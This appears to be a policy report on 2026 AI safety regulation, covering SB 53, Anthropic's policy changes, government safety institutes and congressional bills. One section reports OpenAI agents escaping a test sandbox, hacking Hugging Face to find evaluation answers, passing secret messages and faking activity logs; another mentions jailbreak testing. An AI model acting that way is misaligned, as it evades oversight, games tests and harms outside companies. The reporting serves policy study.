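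In July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 along these lines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added annual audits to check whether developers were following their own safety policies. In its analysis, the committee said that the amendments implemented the working group's advice, and that the audits would start only in 2030 to give enough auditors time to set up in business. By September, lawmakers had removed the audit requirement.

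The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. It also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm. The committee's analysis attributes these changes to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

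The experts and committee staff therefore influenced what the legislature considered more than what it passed. The three sponsoring organisations probably had some influence on the wording too, since sponsors of California bills often supply draft language. They did not get everything they wanted. Encode, one of the three, has since argued that the mandatory audits in SB 1047 would have helped.

Wiener is a lawyer, while Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir. Bores could discuss the technology with companies directly, but his background seems to have mattered less to the final wording than Hochul's wish to match California. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amending bill in January 2026, and the state Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki.

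Some of the same specialists have worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Reuel co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair in Brussels. Ziosi and twelve others wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment on how California should carry out SB 53. According to its contributor notes, Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's working group, has joined Anthropic; and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

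### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Companies had begun to loosen their frameworks before the American laws took effect. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to allow it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its existing protections but made stronger security, meant to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, a recommendation for the industry.

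A second argument, about the tests, was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report this argument and accept much of Anthropic's case in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

They also point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent protections. Anthropic had not corrected the impression that the promise was firm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word.

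In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its justification for developing and releasing its models. It also promised a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund were hostile to the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

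The honesty argument is a fair defence of the new text, but it is also a strong argument against relying on voluntary frameworks, because Anthropic, which invented the format, concluded that it could not keep the most demanding part unilaterally. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

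SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but did not prevent it. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California, the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Even if the pause had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification.

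The law did have some effect on which risks Anthropic had to cover. The company's new voluntary policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations. According to the company's announcement, its compliance framework covers all of these, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk makes them hard to leave out. California can therefore stop a large developer from ignoring a listed risk, but the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

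The EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, goes further. It bars signatories from releasing a model with unacceptable risks, a rule close to the pause that Anthropic removed from its own policy. Anthropic cannot quietly loosen its criteria for acceptable risk, because the AI Office can ask for more evidence and ultimately impose fines.

### OpenAI's agents and the reporting rule

SB 53 had its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside and reached the internet. They apparently broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the hacking evaluation. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack,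 according to Mission Local.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody had been hurt. This was partly because the previous year's amendments had narrowed several categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

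The fourth category is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion seems to be for tests of deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, though KQED describes the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. In late August, after Snow had testified, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California could still decide that this did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk, but the faked logs make a report harder to rule out.

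The EU Code would probably have been easier to apply. It gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, whether or not anyone is killed or injured. There might still have been an argument over the unreleased model that took part.

Most of what the public knows about the incident came from OpenAI and the investigators it chose to admit. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities earlier, in May. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An auditor with legal powers could have asked about both. The audits removed from SB 53 would have begun too late to help, in 2030. SB 1047, Scott Wiener's vetoed bill, would have required annual audits from 2026, and Wiener believes it would have covered the incident.

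### Enforceable promises or self-written rules

Supporters of SB 53 describe it as a way to hold companies to their word. A large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule on statements may also cover claims in voluntary documents. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The law makes the most difference for companies that had published little, since they must now address the subject.

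Critics reply that the companies are writing the rules they will have to follow. Fining developers for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague. A developer that commits to a particular test before every release can be fined for skipping it, but it faces much less risk of a fine if it commits only to "appropriate testing". Anthropic's use of separate documents for its ambitions and its legal duties is compatible with this worry, although the company says it wanted to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks.

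California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any large frontier developer. In Europe the maximum is at least 3%. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity may worry a company more than the fine, but $1 million is unlikely to change a decision about releasing a major model.

Enforcement first requires someone to notice a violation. SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules. The attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments limited who counts as a protected whistleblower. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess,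 manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered that the company had skipped a promised test would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that had added the audits, told her colleagues it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The transparency law had then been in effect for seven months. So far, the critics' reading fits the American laws better than the supporters' does. California can now punish a company for breaking a promise, but it has done little to make companies promise anything demanding or to find out whether they keep their promises. The European system answers more of the criticism because the AI Office receives the full framework and can challenge it, though that depends on how willing the office is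 to reject a company's reasoning.

Some of this could change without a new law. *Trust but Verify* says California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks should contain. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. His office also plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. These hires could compare a company's published framework with its internal test records, which a lawyer working alone would find difficult.

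OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August 2026 for the law to go further. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought stricter rules might also help the company by hindering its competitors. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow the development of advanced AI. A state limit on the speed of development would be a different kind of rule from SB 53, because a company could not change it by editing its own policy.

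## Government safety institutes and their staff

California's attorney general is only now hiring technologists who could check a company's safety claims. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes for this work in November 2023, and the European Commission opened its AI Office the following year. The AI Security Institute in London and CAISI in Washington test models that developers agree to show them, while the AI Office can require access because it enforces a law.

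### Staff, money and powers

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of the British number | Over 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus a share of a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Federal pay scales | EU scales for contract staff |
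| Where senior specialists came from | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford, British intelligence | OpenAI, federal science agencies | Oxford and RAND, among others |
| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By agreement, sometimes before release | Can demand it under the AI Act |
| Powers over companies | None | None | Can evaluate models, demand information and impose fines |
| Publication | Many reports and tools, though much research stays confidential | Public reports halted in June 2026, with at least one exception | Guidelines and codes, while company filings stay confidential |

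An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap, with the British budget almost six times CAISI's, because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer covers AI policy and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so its call for a stronger CAISI is to be expected. But its figures are consistent with the £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute reports. The British institute also has more than £15 million (about $20 million) for grants to outside researchers. This is more than CAISI's total funding this year, although the grants may cover several years.

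British civil service salaries would not attract many AI researchers, so the AI Security Institute adds a large allowance. Its August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers up to £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 "technical allowance". Only the base pay counts towards the employer's pension contribution. Many staff gave up multimillion-dollar salaries at AI companies to work there, according to Startmag's *This is how the British government tests chatbots to uncover AI threats*.

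The British maximum is about $195,000, and ordinary US federal salaries also stop just short of $200,000. Britain's main advantage is therefore probably that it can afford more specialists, rather than that it pays the best ones more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* still treats pay as a problem for CAISI. It proposes an enlarged centre with competitive salaries and special authority to hire outside the normal federal process.

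Several leaders of the British institute came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. CAISI has fewer such people, but its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. Many people consider CAISI's technical staff some of the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer.

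The AI Office has had more trouble with hiring, partly because it needs lawyers and administrators as well as testers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted well over 100 responsibilities for the office and 27 technology specialists recruited in its first two rounds. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, was the first person to join its safety unit. By 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, gave those numbers to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could enforce its own rules.

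The two units that enforce the rules on general-purpose models had 71 people between them when enforcement began in August 2026, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts to open during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A summer recruitment notice from the European Commission (2026) offered only one-year contracts, extendable up to six years in total. A specialist considering a move to Brussels would have to weigh these terms against a permanent job at a laboratory.

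The voluntary system seems to give the institute better access than one might expect. DSIT (2026), the British department that houses the institute, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It describes its access to companies' development approaches as "privileged", but Startmag reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information on how the most advanced models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety plans but withhold their training methods. A developer can also stop cooperating at any time, and the institute's only recourse would be to tell ministers.

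The AI Office does not have that problem, but it has fewer testers. Its legal power to examine a model will be of little use if the office lacks the people to run a long evaluation. The British institute warned in a July 2026 research briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

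### From a test to a policy

An institute's work begins with an agreement that lets its staff use a model, ideally before release. The staff then test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four experts in London asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When the chatbot refused, they tried again with an algorithm they had built for the purpose.

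At the British institute, technical programme managers help choose which questions are worth that effort. According to the job advert, they turn "we should probably look into X" into a project with clear results, check that the research is good enough to inform policy, and discuss it with other government departments.

The company learns about flaws from the findings and can fix them before release. Ministers and officials also get briefings. In London, Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so findings can reach the top of government quickly. Other agencies can use the results in guidance. For example, the institute has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. It also shares its methods through Inspect, its free, open-source software for running evaluations, which DSIT calls an international reference point.

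How these practices reach legislators is harder to document. The clearest case is Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, the two vice-chairs for the EU Code of Practice who had worked at the British institute. But the institute seconded neither of them to Brussels, and nobody has shown that a particular clause came from its research.

It is even harder to trace a single test result from the laboratory to a decision. The best public example involves Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. CAISI and the British institute tested it together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. CAISI's parent agency, the US standards agency NIST, published the preliminary assessment that month. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition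 with China, quoted the assessment in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and asked how the department would prevent similar models from causing cyber incidents (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

A published finding gave a member of Congress something specific to ask about, which is useful, but there is no public sign that it led to a rule or a decision.

CAISI had a much better chance to affect a decision in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff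 Susie Wiles and the former AI czar David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. According to Anthropic, CAISI had by then judged the company's safeguards strong, but nothing published shows whether that judgment or the pressure mattered more.

No public document connects a particular test by either institute to a binding rule. Some connections may exist in private briefings, especially in Britain, where Parliament has passed no law on frontier models that a test result could inform. The AI Office has a shorter route from testing to rules because it writes the guidelines, examines the models and enforces the Act. Expert advice did reach its guidelines on compute, but that advice came from the Joint Research Centre and its pool of specialists, not from testing a model.

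The effect on companies is easier to see. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because companies decide what goes into these documents and some of CAISI's work is classified. But it suggests that an institute with no legal powers can get a company to change its product if the institute has enough skilled people and the company wants to hear from them.

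### CAISI's history

The Biden administration created CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It had no authority to make companies cooperate, so it negotiated agreements, signed in 2024, that let its staff test major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release.

The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it in June 2025. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards were voluntary and had never limited anyone. The institute continued to test models, and the administration directed it in the AI Action Plan to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another in May 2026.

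In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as CAISI's director. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. He held the job for four days. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

Officials and critics give different accounts of what happened. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported for the conservative Daily Signal that Burns was still completing his paperwork when the department "decided to move in a different direction". According to Transformer, the White House stepped in to remove him after he had started as director, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

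The critics' explanation is more convincing than a conflict of interest, because the public statement praised Fall's scientific leadership and did not mention any conflict. The department could reasonably have argued that someone who had just left Anthropic should not be in charge of testing its models, though recusal might have dealt with that concern.

Fall's first weeks looked promising. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered joint research and testing before and after release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running but had been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's priorities and the AI Action Plan. CAISI now had agreements with five of the leading American developers.

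A few days later, the web page announcing the new agreements disappeared. A source told Axios that CAISI staff were instructed to take it down but not told why (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*). Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department would comment on the record about why the page was removed or whether the testing would go ahead. Officials were arguing at the time about whether civilians at Commerce or the national security agencies should test advanced models. The deletion is consistent with that dispute, but it could also have resulted from a disagreement about the timing of the announcement.

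Trump's June executive order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report. CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort", a description that does not explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

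Officials worried about attackers misusing models such as Anthropic's Mythos. That concern would justify removing dangerous details from the reports, but it's harder to see why it would require withholding a model's overall score or CAISI's comparison of Chinese and American models.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that published results help outside researchers and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese models. He wanted CAISI to work with the NSA and publish what it could. In his August letter, Khanna made the narrower complaint that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared after the June instruction, so the halt was not complete, at least at first. But by November the Associated Press was reporting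 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary". The department's April announcement had described him as the "next Director", without calling him interim or acting. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, also took over as acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

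### Reporting to the White House

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who would lead the administration's work on AI. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

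The Force has four leaders, including Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director who runs the Tech Force hiring programme. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Even so, by early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Companies that remember the June restrictions will probably take the deadline seriously.

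CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it instead mentioned the new Force, American leadership, and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

Critics fear that the White House could turn technical findings into political ones, or that CAISI might soften its results to please the technology industry. They can point to the uneven treatment of companies in 2026. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Anthropic's Fable 5, yet only Fable 5 faced export restrictions, after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the administration regularly blocks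 the release of new models without specifying its criteria. If CAISI's results are secret and its staff answer to the president's advisers, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision to hold back a model was based on the evidence.

Others think that being close to the president could help CAISI by bringing it more money and more attention from decision-makers. The events of June give this argument some support. CAISI had the expertise and had tested the model, but officials outside it made the decision, and nobody had to listen to its staff. An institute that reports directly to the White House at least has a better chance of taking part in such decisions.

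Britain's AI Security Institute is close to power and still publishes. It advertises its "direct lines to No. 10" and also has an interim director, so neither closeness to power nor the lack of a permanent director explains CAISI's troubles on its own. But the British institute has a large, stable budget, and ministers have let it publish results about models from American companies on which Britain depends. CAISI's new arrangement gives it neither such a budget nor such permission. An informal reporting line can disappear when an adviser leaves, and it gives CAISI's staff no right to have their findings considered. CAISI may not gain influence from the arrangement, and there is already less public evidence as a result.

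### Bills that would create a regulator

Congress has spent much of 2026 discussing how to give CAISI a legal basis. No statute sets out its duties, so an administration can reorganise or ignore it. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and moved it out of NIST. LawAI described CAISI's new role as "quasi-regulatory", because it would license and oversee private auditors. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations. The draft would also have overridden more state law than most Democrats would accept, which all but ended its chances in the current Congress.

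OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI. Its June proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, builds on the testing that companies already do with the government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal would also have Congress adopt much of what California, New York and Illinois require and then stop states from going further. A developer can sincerely want a competent federal tester and also prefer a single regulator to a separate one in each state.

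A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's current work into law and require a study of whether to move it or give it more authority. Members of the House Science Committee wanted to add much more money, but a procedural rule limited the amount to $20 million. Some of them have also discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and its officials may not welcome findings that a profitable product is dangerous. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

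Obernolte and Trahan's next attempt, the FRONTIER Act, appeared in July. It shortened the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and created a public register of large frontier developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have suffered harm. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have found it much harder to avoid reporting its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which California's officials decided fell below their law's threshold. The bill also required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audited.

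Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

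| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

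The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer has seen it. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented the plan as a response to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy said the plan would bring in "an outside set of eyes".

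CAISI would also be able to require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This would greatly expand CAISI's authority, since it currently cannot compel companies even to answer its enquiries.

The argument over who should do the testing is partly about what anyone knows how to test. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers on the ground that adequate tests do not exist yet and people will have to invent and reinvent them quickly. Competing organisations may well do this faster than a federal agency. But a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason not to upset them, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act included an annual check on independence.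 Government evaluators could use classified information about threats and would not need the company's business, but they would work for a department whose leadership removed one CAISI director after four days.

Staffing would be the first practical obstacle. Placing ten evaluators at each of five companies would take 50 people, which could easily be most of CAISI's current workforce. They would also need to be skilled enough to question the people who built the model. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and does not try to place a permanent team in every laboratory. Any of the three bills would therefore need money and faster hiring as well as new powers.

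The SAFE AI Act's timetable is also a problem, because the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders stopping a model would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to begin. Until then, the government could halt a model without the evaluators and standards needed to show that the halt was justified. The Act would give firmer legal backing to decisions like the one the department made about Fable 5 in June, but would at first do little to improve the evidence behind them.

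None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, a month before the current Congress ends. Members will have to reintroduce the bills in January, when Democrats take control. A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI or leave it with nothing to do. But the White House could still repeat most of what it did in 2026 unless the statute also protected the director's job and required CAISI to publish its findings.

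## What the evidence shows about influence

Nobody can observe how a law would have read without a particular fellow, secondee or official, so claims about their influence rest on indirect evidence. Most of that evidence is weaker than either their critics or their supporters suggest.

### Five kinds of evidence

Most claims of influence start with matching text. If a clause repeats an adviser's number or wording, the drafter may have copied the adviser, or both may have copied someone else. RAND recommended red-teaming in 2023, but so did many others, so finding red-teaming in Executive Order 14110 is weak evidence of RAND's influence. RAND's proposal to use the Defense Production Act for AI reporting was much less common, so finding it in the order is better evidence.

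Timing can rule out influence, since advice that arrives after officials have settled a text cannot have shaped it. But it is only weak evidence that earlier advice did shape a text. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no reply, so the only evidence is the sequence of events.

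Drafters know more than anyone else about what happened, but they have reasons to exaggerate or play down their part. *Our impact*, published by the TechCongress fellowship, credits its fellows with helping to organise the Senate hearing with OpenAI's Sam Altman and with "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with forced labour. TechCongress depends on donors, so it benefits from such claims. RAND had the opposite incentive when critics accused it of writing the executive order, so its admission that it had supplied recommendations is more credible than a boast would be.

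Records obtained by request, such as emails and contracts, are hard to dispute but often don't show whether someone influenced policy. The released records on Benjamin Buchanan's time at the White House show who paid his salary but not what he drafted. The Freedom of Information Act also does not cover Congress or the president's closest advisers, which excludes many of the offices where fellows and drafters work.

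The best evidence would come from comparing offices or governments that had technical staff with similar ones that did not. But an office that asks for an AI fellow probably cares about AI already and might have written the same bill anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning help at random or by following people as they change jobs.

### Staff and fellows in Congress

*Puppetmasters or Pawns* (Kao and Ji, 2025) used payroll records from the US House of Representatives to follow about 2,800 staffers who moved between members' offices from 2016 to 2022. If a staffer's new office began producing more bills when they arrived and their old office produced fewer, the staffer was probably productive. Kao and Ji estimate that staff account for at least 40% of the gap in bills written between high-output and low-output offices. The effect began in the quarter a staffer arrived and ended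 in the quarter they left.

Staff mattered less once a bill's progress depended on others. In one version of the analysis, they accounted for 49% of the gap in bills produced but only 20% to 25% of the gap in bills that left committee or passed the House. The study also provides less evidence about the content of bills than about their number. Elected members accounted for most of the left-right differences between offices, but staff accounted for about 80% of the differences on less partisan questions. AI safety may be closer to these less partisan questions, since it has supporters and opponents in both parties.

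*The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) found that offices that exchanged senior staff were more alike in how effectively they moved legislation. Their votes were also more alike than expected, but only when the analysis included policy staff as well as senior staff. Offices that were already similar may hire from one another, and statistical controls can only partly rule this out.

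Both studies cover ordinary staff, who are paid by the office and often hope to rise within it. Fellows stay for about a year, and research on them is less encouraging. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) compared science and engineering fellows with the legislative staff they worked beside. Fellows had less trouble finding and using scientific information but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, did not use it more often to help an office make up its mind. Like other staff, they mostly used it to defend positions the office already held. *Comparing Scientists’ and Non-Scientists’ Use of Science in Congress* (Fancy Comma, 2024) gives the split among staff as 70% for defending positions and 30% for forming or revising them, with the same pattern among fellows.

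An AI fellow could therefore make a senator much better at arguing for a bill without changing its text. The research covered energy, environment and science, though, and AI may be different. A contributor from the same research project suggests in *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that evidence can affect decisions more when a subject is new and the parties have not yet taken sides. AI probably fit that description better in 2023 than it does now.

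The only randomised trial among these studies tested help from outside researchers rather than fellows. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme that matched randomly chosen congressional offices with experts on children and families. The 48 offices in the control group could use publicly available research resources, according to Inverse's *For the people*. Offices matched with experts were over 20% more likely to introduce bills on the subject that included research evidence, but they did not introduce more bills.

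Because assignment was random, the programme probably caused the difference. But the programme's own team ran the trial, and a bill can mention research without requiring anything new. The Brennan Center cites a finding that bills with research language were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee. This could mean evidence persuades legislators, or that well-organised offices are better at both citing research and passing bills.

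### Why a high placement rate says little

Fellowships mostly publish figures on where their fellows go, such as the 100% placement rate that Founders Pledge reported for Horizon. These figures show that offices want experts they don't have to pay and that the experts like the work. They don't measure influence, because they would be just as high if fellows did only routine work, such as answering constituents' letters, or if their offices ignored them. They would also be the same if each office would otherwise have hired someone with similar views.

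Counts of work done are a little more informative. *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise* (Jones et al., 2025) reports that a Missouri programme had supported 13 fellows and answered over 200 research requests from state lawmakers between 2020 and 2022, "touching over 150 bills in 2022 alone". That total doesn't measure influence, because it could include bills for which a fellow only wrote a memo that nobody read.

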